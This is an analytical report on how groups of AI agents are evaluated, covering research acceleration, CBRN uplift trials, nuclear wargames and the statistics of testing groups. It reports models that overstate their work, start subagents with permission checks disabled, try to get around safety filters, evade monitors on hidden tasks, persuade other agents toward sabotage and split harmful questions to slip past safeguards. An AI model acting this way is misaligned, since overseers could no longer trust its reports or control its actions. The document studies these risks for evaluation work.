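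Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability with a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't accelerate research much. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of them. For example, it made one piece of low-level code run 449 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of human work. The company still publishes these scores but no longer relies on them, so its finding now depends heavily on the judgement of its own staff.

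Anthropic cites no multi-agent test as evidence for this finding. Its monitoring of the company's overall pace partly fills this gap, because any gain from agents working in groups should raise that pace. However, Anthropic would detect such a gain only after it had happened, and it acknowledges that its indicators lag, which makes a very recent acceleration hard to detect. Testing groups of agents before release could provide an earlier warning.

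In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had expressed less confidence in its August risk report than in earlier ones. Anthropic said this was because the most concrete tests had become too easy for its models and because it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. It tested Mythos 5.1 on CoBench instead of the old research tasks. CoBench places a model at a past moment in the company's work, with the code, logs and internal messages of that time. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench would suit tests of groups, since several agents could follow different leads through the same logs, and evaluators could compare them with a single agent given the same total budget.

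METR also tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A group of agents would probably help most with tasks like the training contest, where many agents can try different changes and a clear score shows which work. More agents may do little to improve a model's judgement about which questions are worth pursuing.

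Outsiders have difficulty checking the evidence that would show the effect of groups of agents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. For that review, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document with some results from its internal monitoring for acceleration.

### Teams of agents in system cards

Anthropic tests groups of agents, but it reports the results among general capabilities such as reading charts. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared a single agent with two kinds of group. In the first, five or ten agents all see the task and exchange messages, and one of them coordinates the work and is responsible for the final answer. In the second, a lead agent can create any number of subagents, and each subagent sees only the instructions the lead gives it. Every agent has a limit of 1 million tokens.

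These tests began before Opus 5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, included a section on multi-agent search. The usual test is BrowseComp, which involves finding information that is hard to locate on the web. The table gives results for three later models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's corrected system card, and those for Opus 4.8 from R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5*.

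| Model | One agent | Group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The gains are fairly small, and the way Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores made that model's gain look larger. Anthropic found that agents had sometimes reached answers in unintended ways. It marked three such answers from the single agent as wrong. For the group, it blocked the leaked material and reran 11 questions, and the group got 8 of them right. Losing three answers lowered the single agent's score by 0.24 points, so the group's eight correct answers added about 0.64. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the group's answers wrong instead, the gain would have been about 2.2 points.

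#### The gain at equal cost

Anthropic doesn't state how much a group gains over one agent at equal cost. The closest comparison is between a ten-agent team and a single agent with the same total limit of 10 million tokens, but their costs may differ because an agent can stop well before its limit. Anthropic describes groups as reaching a given score faster but at a higher cost, which implies that a single agent is cheaper for any score it can reach.

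The team of five was 5.6 times as fast as the single agent with a 10-million-token limit, and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little more time. Part of the speed-up comes from the token limits, because each team member must stop after 1 million tokens, while the single agent can work through 10 million in sequence.

ProgramBench is closer to research engineering. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests check the result. On 166 of these tasks, a team of five agents reached an average score of 0.6 about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but used more tokens. Limited to the number of tokens the single agent used, the team would presumably have scored below 0.6.

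The lead agent with subagents achieved the highest final score. But the single agent had a limit of 1 million tokens, while each subagent added another million to the group's limit. The result is inconclusive under the rule Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes for such comparisons, because the single-agent baseline had fewer resources.

Comparisons at unequal cost also matter for this threat, because a developer in a race might pay more to finish sooner. But a developer with many projects can keep five agents busy by giving each its own project, which avoids the overhead of coordination. A team is most useful when other work can't proceed until one project is finished.

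Even then, the effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the work the team speeds up. If agents do a share f of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose that half of a project is programming and that a team does it 2.2 times as fast, as on ProgramBench. The project then runs about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast, the rate that Anthropic looks for. Anthropic reports that AI currently speeds up engineering more than research judgement. To pass a doubling, agents would therefore have to take over more kinds of work, and adding agents to the same programming tasks would not be enough.

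This also helps explain why individual productivity can rise faster than progress. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview's system card in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that the effect on its overall progress was less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high, which would make the gap smaller.

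#### The September card

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports only one multi-agent benchmark, ProgramBench. As before, the team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 faster than one agent but at a higher cost. This time the team was twice as fast. The card still includes no figure for the gain at equal cost.

Anthropic improved how it measures time. For Opus 5, it had calculated how long each agent's work should take and used the longest total, but it did not describe any allowance for agents that wait for one another. If one agent writes a component in ten minutes and a second then needs ten minutes to build on it, the work takes 20 minutes, but a method that ignores waiting would record ten. The September method adds the first agent's time to the second's. This change may explain some of the fall from 2.2 to 2, but the models also differ, and Opus 5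 took over on a small number of turns when safety filters blocked Fable 5.1.

### Ten to eighty agents building a game

Anthropic studied how dozens of agents maintain one large project, which neither benchmark requires. In 12-hour runs, it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, these agents had to build on one another's work.

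The experiment also compared prompts for organising the group. One told agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form (such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers), and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for a human player.

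Anthropic couldn't distinguish the models by the quality of the games, so it measured how the agents worked together. To change the project, an agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add its code to the main version. The first measure is the share of these proposals that had been added to the main version by the end of the run.

The second measure is code sharing. If an agent wrote a share s of a file, the others wrote 1 − s. Anthropic averages this over all the files the agent worked on, and gives more weight to files of which it wrote a larger share:

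code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s.

An agent scores 0 if it writes whole files by itself, 0.9 if it writes a tenth of each of ten files, and 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17, if it writes all of one file and half of another. Anthropic reports the median agent's score in each group.

The five models fell into three patterns:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but rarely got their changes accepted. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most unfinished. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
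- **Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** got most of their changes accepted, but the median agent kept its files almost entirely to itself.
- **Claude Sonnet 5** combined a high acceptance rate with more code sharing than the other models that got most of their changes accepted.

Acceptance could collapse in large groups because each change has more chances to conflict with another. Suppose each agent has one open change and any two changes conflict with probability 2%. A given change then avoids conflict with probability 0.98^9, or 83%, in a group of ten, and 0.98^79, or 20%, in a group of 80. Agents can avoid these conflicts by dividing up the files so that their changes never overlap. Nearly every change is then accepted, even if no agent has read another's code or checked that the parts fit together.

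Agents can have a high acceptance rate without cooperating. A low code-sharing score isn't always a failure, because human programmers also divide large projects into parts with separate owners, and a high score could mean that agents keep overwriting one another's code. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to know whether the finished program works.

ProgramBench provides such a score, so Anthropic could run its groups of 80 agents on it and record both measures of cooperation. The game experiment also lacks a matched baseline, because its smallest group had ten agents.

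### Pooling evidence and dividing up ideas

Research also requires agents to combine what they know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and the group's combined private facts favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted.

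Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups built on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly every time. The models could evidently interpret the facts but failed to combine them, either because agents didn't mention what they knew or because others gave it too little weight.

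This qualifies Tran and Kiela's argument that groups might help when their members hold different evidence. Agents with different evidence can gain from talking, but they still have to share that evidence and revise their conclusions. A research team could have the same problem if several agents agree on an explanation and one has run the experiment that disproves it. The improvement with Mythos 5 suggests that tests on older models may underestimate how well groups of current models perform.

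Agents may also explore too few different ideas. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers (programs that simulate light to draw images) or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. A research group that converged like this would have far fewer independent lines of work than it had agents.

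The automated research experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) gives agents a shared forum and leaderboard, which could help them avoid duplicating work. Smith and colleagues replicated this experiment for their persuasion test.

The leaderboard is particularly useful to evaluators because it measures research progress directly. To measure how much sharing helps, they could use the same two controls as for Anthropic's vulnerability search: agents without a forum, and agents without a forum that each start from a different idea.

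### Agents that corrupt the research

Smith and colleagues found that an agent could use a forum for sharing discoveries to persuade another agent to pursue an unproductive line of safety research. They say their work focuses on the capability to influence, whereas earlier research sabotage evaluations, including work by Benton and colleagues in 2024, focus on the outcome of sabotage. Evaluators need to measure both, because an agent may persuade others without damaging the final result, or damage it without persuading anyone.

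Anthropic uses two tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, to measure whether a model can carry out a hidden task without being detected. It reports that Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. It considers Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at such tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These results concern how well a model hides its own work. Agents that cover for one another might be harder to catch, but they would also have to communicate, which would give a monitor more to look for.

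#### Errors without a saboteur

Agents can corrupt research without intending to. In its review of internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts even when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. A researcher who receives such a report can check it, but in a group of agents, others may build on its claims before anyone checks them.

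Anthropic's monitoring also found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with their permission checks turned off. This failure is specific to groups, because it involves an agent under controls handing work to one without them. These cases belonged to a wider set of problems, including attempts to get around safety filters, that affected fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A project that used a million responses could still contain up to 100 affected ones. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and had no independent goal. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

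Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. Those disclosures have therefore changed the assessment more than any published test of agents corrupting research together.

#### One liar and several

Anthropic has tested how well an agent copes with a source that lies. The agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlap, so the false ones eventually contradict those of the honest scouts, but nobody tells the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

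The scouts follow scripts, as the teammates did in Check Point's experiment, so this tests only one agent's scepticism. Newer models generally did better, which is encouraging for research where one agent checks the work of others.

But the test is much easier than one in which several agents lie together. When two honest scouts contradict the liar, the agent can tell which scout to distrust. If two of the four scouts told the same lie, the agent could get two reports supporting each version. If three did, trusting the majority would lead it to reject the only honest source.

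Evaluators could adapt the Wen experiment to test this. They would plant varying numbers of dishonest agents in the research group and measure how much worse its final result became, and whether an honest agent noticed. For each number, they would run three versions: one where the dishonest agents could coordinate, one where each had to act alone, and one where the planted agents instead made random errors at the same rate. Comparing the first two would show the effect of collusion, and comparing them with the third would show whether the group was vulnerable to deception or just to mistakes. To study propensity, evaluators would leave out any instruction to be dishonest and watch whether agents under pressure to report progress began to support one another's false claims.

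## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Researchers have tested groups of agents on hacking, running businesses and AI research. No published test appears to measure whether several agents would give someone more help building a CBRN weapon than a single agent would, even though nearly all the safety frameworks that METR compared cover these weapons.

### A narrow search and some near misses

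The evidence for this gap is limited. Three searches of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, found no such test in papers from 2025 onwards. The searches did not cover publications from RAND (a policy research organisation), SecureBio (a nonprofit that builds biosecurity tests), AISI or most developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports on groups of agents that search the web and write programs, but describes no group working on a chemical or biological task.

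Even a complete search could not rule out unpublished tests. Researchers who publish often withhold details, such as the exact questions they asked.

The closest published work is *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), which compares two AI systems for biological research with three general-purpose chatbots but does not measure the effect of interaction between agents. It covers ten categories of request that someone could misuse and scores each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for the most practical kind of help. The research systems scored 2 or 3 in every category, and the chatbots mostly scored 0.

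One of the research systems, K-Dense Analyst, is a team of agents under a lead agent. The other, Biomni, helped about as readily, and its developers present it as a single agent. Both research systems also differ from the chatbots in their underlying models and safeguards, so the comparison provides no evidence that the number of agents mattered. It also measures how readily the systems helped, not whether their help would have been useful.

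Provatas and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Biomni's model with and without the software that lets it plan and use tools. On questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, the software raised the score from 74.6% to 78.5%. It corrected nearly half of the model's wrong answers, or about 12% of all answers. Since the score rose by only 3.9 points, roughly 8% of answers must have changed from right to wrong. Running the model twice without the software would show how many answers change by chance. The software also included a search tool, so the gain could have come from search alone rather than from planning or extra agents.

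*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a few simulated multi-agent scenarios with a chemical or biological theme. These scenarios test whether agents get around restrictions, not how much the agents would help a person.

### What Anthropic tests instead

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

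Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test on Opus 5 and set a mark for each that it would consider notable.

| Test | Relevant threshold | Mark | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers make | CB-1 | Lower of two levels of concern | Not reached |
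| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark |
| Predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell will assemble | CB-2 | A standard protein model | Above the mark |

All five concern biology. Anthropic did no dedicated expert testing for chemical weapons on this model, and neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

A high score on the CB-1 tests suggests that the model could provide the knowledge and planning a novice lacks, but it is weak evidence about whether the novice could then do the laboratory work. Anthropic says it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it had and applies the corresponding safeguards. A test with several agents would therefore be unlikely to change Anthropic's CB-1 classification, although it could show that the safeguards need to be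 stronger.

The CB-2 classification is more open to change. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 doesn't cross this threshold, despite its high scores on both relevant tests. Anthropic considers those tests early indicators of skills that a weapons developer would need but that wouldn't be enough alone.

Anthropic also relied on a legitimate protein-design project, in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and produce 30 designs. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, each time spending hours on elaborate checks of its own work. In one attempt it abandoned part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing.

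Three runs are very few. A second agent might also have prevented the failure by noticing that the first was stuck and telling it to move on. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore about Opus 5 working alone, whereas the threshold concerns a team that could presumably run as many copies as it could afford. Adding a supervising agent to the same project would be an easy way to test whether this difference matters.

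#### A test that is nearly multi-agent

One version of the RNA test comes close to a multi-agent evaluation. Anthropic gave each model eight reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, along with their scores, and asked it to improve on them. This counts as more than one agent by the criterion in *PACE*, because one line of work uses the output of others. However, information flows only from the earlier attempts to the new one.

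Anthropic compares the results with those of models that started without the reports. Models with the reports had 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, while the others had two hours and one million tokens, so any improvement could come from the extra time. A fairer baseline would give a model without the reports the larger budget, plus the tokens that the eight earlier attempts used.

#### Expert testing and uplift trials

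Anthropic also uses two costlier methods for some models. In expert red teaming, specialists question a model and judge whether its answers would help a real project. They can assess things that an automated test leaves out, such as whether a plan is practical, but the results depend on which experts take part and how well they use the model. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with or without the model to measure how much it actually helps them.

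Anthropic did neither for Opus 5 because it judged that the model didn't advance beyond Mythos 5. This is a reasonable way to save effort if Mythos 5 was tested thoroughly, but the Opus 5 results therefore include no direct measurement of uplift.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

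The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill many people.

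Other results suggest that AI helped a little. When the task was to keep cells alive, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

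#### What mid-2025 models can still tell us

The trial can't set an upper limit on the help current models provide. Models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project.

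Models in mid-2025 outscored experts on several tests of biological knowledge, yet novices in the study who used them did not complete the core tasks more often than those who did not. Opus 5's score of 0.59 on virology questions, though well above the experts' average, is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with it.

The participants' experience also suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping. In one task, the models often made design mistakes and recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but better text answers won't necessarily teach someone to handle delicate samples.

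The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later trial that compares how much Beam and Kimi K3, an existing model, help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison makes sense for deciding whether releasing Beam adds risk. The report concludes that neither model offers meaningful help, but it also cites the small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons to call the result inconclusive. The trial also covers only planning, so it can't measure laboratory skill.

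#### Adding a team of agents to a trial

None of these trials tested a team of agents. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), uplift studies before a model's release typically assess one model at a time. Participants in the Hong trial could use several models at once and could have copied one model's answer into another for a second opinion. But the participant then has to coordinate the models, and a novice may not know which answers need checking.

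A trial could add a third group whose participants use a team of agents, with the same total budget as a single agent. It would need many more people. If 6% succeed with one agent and 12% with a team, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.06² ≈ 350.

That is more than four times the size of each group in the Hong trial. Measuring how many steps each person completes would probably require fewer participants, since almost everyone makes some progress. Researchers could start with a cheaper experiment that tests the agents alone on design and planning tasks, and recruit people only if the team did clearly better.

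### What several agents might add

Several agents might have an advantage over one because they can specialise. A weapons project needs several kinds of expertise, and agents with different instructions, tools and reference material could each take one part. The specialist hacking agents built on GPT-4 had this advantage, although much of their success came from the documents they could read.

Teams of this kind already do legitimate science. K-Dense Analyst divides the analysis of biological data among agents. Google's AI co-scientist has separate agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and in the Virtual Lab a lead agent directs agents with different scientific specialisms. Hong and colleagues cite the co-scientist and the Virtual Lab as examples of AI working successfully with trained researchers, and suggest that novices may gain less because they can't judge the answers or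 ask the right follow-up questions. If so, teams of agents would matter more for the well-resourced group in CB-2 than for the novice in CB-1.

Much of a successful project's gain could come from generating many ideas and choosing the best, rather than from dividing the work among agents. To measure how much the division contributed, researchers would need to compare the team with a matched baseline.

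The RNA test would suit such a comparison because it has a numerical score, uses unpublished data and involves no weapon. Anthropic already runs eight separate attempts per model. It could also run eight agents that share their findings, then compare the sequence they choose with the one a selecting agent picks from eight separate attempts. Both setups should have the same total cost. The selecting agent shouldn't see the true scores, because a real team wouldn't know them before doing the laboratory work.

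A second advantage is that agents can check one another's work. This could especially help novices, who are less able to catch a model's mistakes. But copies of one model often miss the same errors, and a reviewer that approves a wrong answer may only make the user more confident in it. Opus 5's protein-design runs also show that checking can take up all the available time. It would take testing to find out whether a second agent would shorten the checking or add to it.

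The third possible advantage is that a team can split a project so that no single request looks harmful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests this on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts worked better than leading methods of tricking a model into answering it directly. A monitor that looked for patterns across many conversations helped, but attackers could still often avoid detection.

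A person can split a question by hand, so this danger doesn't require several agents. Agents could split questions faster and over a much longer project, as they did with tasks in the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. The comparison suggested for hacking teams, with normal safeguards on, would also work here if the single agent could open separate conversations. Evaluators could measure the effect of splitting without producing anything dangerous by using harmless tasks that the safeguards block only for the test.

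### Nuclear wargames

In some published tests, several agents decide whether to use nuclear weapons that they already have. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises.

Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's action, announce an intention and privately choose an action, which doesn't have to match the announcement. They choose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaces a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and it tells only the affected model that this was an accident.

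In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident escalated an already extreme action.

Chance could easily explain the differences between models. Each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so 86%, 79% and 64% correspond to 12, 11 and 9 cases out of 14. The gap between games with and without deadlines is larger. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from the effect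 of the rest of the scenario.

Rivera and colleagues studied the same problem earlier in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to Payne, they found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. He also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The comparison with experts is valuable because a high rate of escalation might otherwise reflect the scenario more than the model.

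These wargames test conflict between agents and are relevant to governments that might use AI advice in a crisis. They measure what a model tends to do when it plays a leader, which may differ from what it would recommend to a real one. A model that recognizes the scenario as a game with a winner and a loser also has less reason to make concessions than a leader whose country could be destroyed. Whether a model escalates in these games also doesn't show how much it could help someone build a weapon.

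Payne's design could also measure how much the interaction between models contributes to escalation. Each model would play against a script that repeats an opponent's moves from an earlier game, regardless of how the model responds. If models escalated just as often against the script, the opponent's reactions would not be the cause of the escalation.

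## Why most threat models lack a multi-agent test

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a team of agents is better than one at helping someone build a weapon, copying models to new machines, or running an influence campaign among real people. Possible reasons include rules that refer to single models, cost, the number of runs required, the difficulty of scoring a group of agents, the danger of running one, and secrecy. Each explains only some of the gaps.

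### Rules written for one model

Safety-framework thresholds for cyber offence generally describe a single model, so a company that tests only what its framework requires has little reason to test a group. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's highest level, Critical, by independently discovering unknown flaws in secure systems, or by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The cyber threshold in METR's template, which companies can adapt for their own frameworks, begins "An AI model that can autonomously execute cyberattacks". Evaluators could apply either threshold to a team of agents that all run on one model, but neither requires them to.

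OpenAI also uses a broader term, "systems", which could cover several agents working together. It writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "Covered systems that reach High capability must have safeguards" before it deploys them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes even closer to describing a group, because it depends on whether the company's models could replace all of its researchers, which would take many agents at once. But Anthropic cites no multi-agent test as evidence on that threshold, so changing the wording may not be enough.

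The choice of risks may matter more than the wording. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. In 2025, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological weapons did not, and OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for them. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse to address it.

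OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it, so a risk with no good test goes untracked, and OpenAI then has less reason to build one. This may help explain why self-replication and nuclear weapons lack group tests, but it doesn't explain why biology, which OpenAI does track, lacks them too.

#### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says the chapter is for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". The same passage says that risk assessment should consider the system architecture and other software that a provider can reasonably expect to surround the model, so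 the chapter's focus on models does not seem to be a reason to test them alone.

Other parts of the Code provide better grounds for testing groups of agents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance) to match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of the people who might misuse it.

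The state-backed hacking group GTG-1002 used an orchestrated team of AI agents in 2025, so an evaluator who tests only one agent arguably hasn't matched the capabilities of likely attackers. This argument requires no new rule. It is weaker for novices who want a biological weapon, because they may well use an ordinary chatbot.

According to the institute's summary, developers currently meet the rule by reporting flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, whether at least one of five attempts succeeded. These measures give a single agent more resources. They are a good start on a matched baseline, but nobody has yet compared that baseline with a team of agents.

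#### Risks without an owner

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the rules may soon change. Most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given biological and cyber risks separate owners, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes. How agents coordinate matters for both risks, so each owner could reasonably expect the other to study it.

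Responsibility for testing is even less clear when agents come from different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish between settings where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share a set of rules, and where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A developer's safety framework fits the first setting best. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's clearly makes the company responsible for testing whether agents built on Claude and GPT models would fix prices together. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

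### The cost of the runs

Even tests with two agents require a lot of runs. For *Inter-Agent Influence*, with six influencing models, three targets, seven scenarios and four conditions, the researchers planned 100 repeats of each combination:

6 × 3 × 7 × 4 × 100 = 50,400 runs.

They recorded 54,489 conversations, of which 52,381 were usable. These used about 2.63 billion input tokens and 868 million output tokens, including the models' reasoning. Pilots and discarded runs added another 6,670 conversations.

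The researchers don't report what they paid. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the main runs would have cost about $21,000. The experiment needed no special hardware, because the models ran on commercial services and laptops were enough to manage it. It might be too expensive for a student, but a developer or a government institute could afford it.

Long tasks use far more tokens. AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network The Last Ones. If comparing a team with a single agent took 160 attempts by each, the comparison would use up to 32 billion tokens, about nine times as many as the whole influence study. This may be a serious obstacle to realistic cyber tests.

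#### How many groups to test

The number of possible groups also grows quickly. If evaluators have m models and want groups of n agents, and a group may include several copies of one model, the number of different groups is

C(m + n − 1, n).

Six models make 21 possible pairs and 252 groups of five, if a model can appear more than once in a group. If each agent has a different role, so that it matters which model fills which role, there are 36 pairs and 7,776 groups of five. Repeating the influence study's seven scenarios, four conditions and 100 runs for each of the 252 groups would take 705,600 runs, and each run would be longer because five agents have to read one another's messages.

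Few threat models require testing all these combinations. A developer that wants to know whether its new model is more dangerous in a team can start with a team of copies, which is only one combination. The number of combinations matters more for conflict and collusion between agents from different companies, because a model's behaviour can depend on the other models in the group. Evaluators could test a sample of mixed groups, but they might miss an unusually harmful one.

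Cost better explains the lack of tests that need human participants. A trial of whether a team of agents helps novices with laboratory work might need about 350 participants in each group, who would need weeks of supervision. Testing whether a coordinated campaign changes people's political views would also require many participants.

Cost doesn't explain why developers' assessments of automated AI research lack group tests. Anthropic paid to run groups of up to 80 agents for 12 hours to build a fantasy game.

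### Agents in a group are not independent

Suppose that agents break a rule in 30% of runs, and evaluators want to know whether a change to the test raises this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

independent runs. Sixteen groups of ten agents also produce 160 results, but these are not independent. Agents in the same group read the same messages and react to the same events, so one early violation may lead to several more.

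Statisticians describe this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents in the same group are no more alike than agents in different groups, and 1 if all the agents in a group always do the same thing. In groups of n agents, the number of agents required increases by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With ten agents per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Each condition then needs about 590 agents, or 59 groups. The table shows how the requirement changes with the correlation and group size.

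| Agents per group | Correlation (ρ) | Agents per condition | Groups per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | about 590 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.6 | about 1,020 | 102 |
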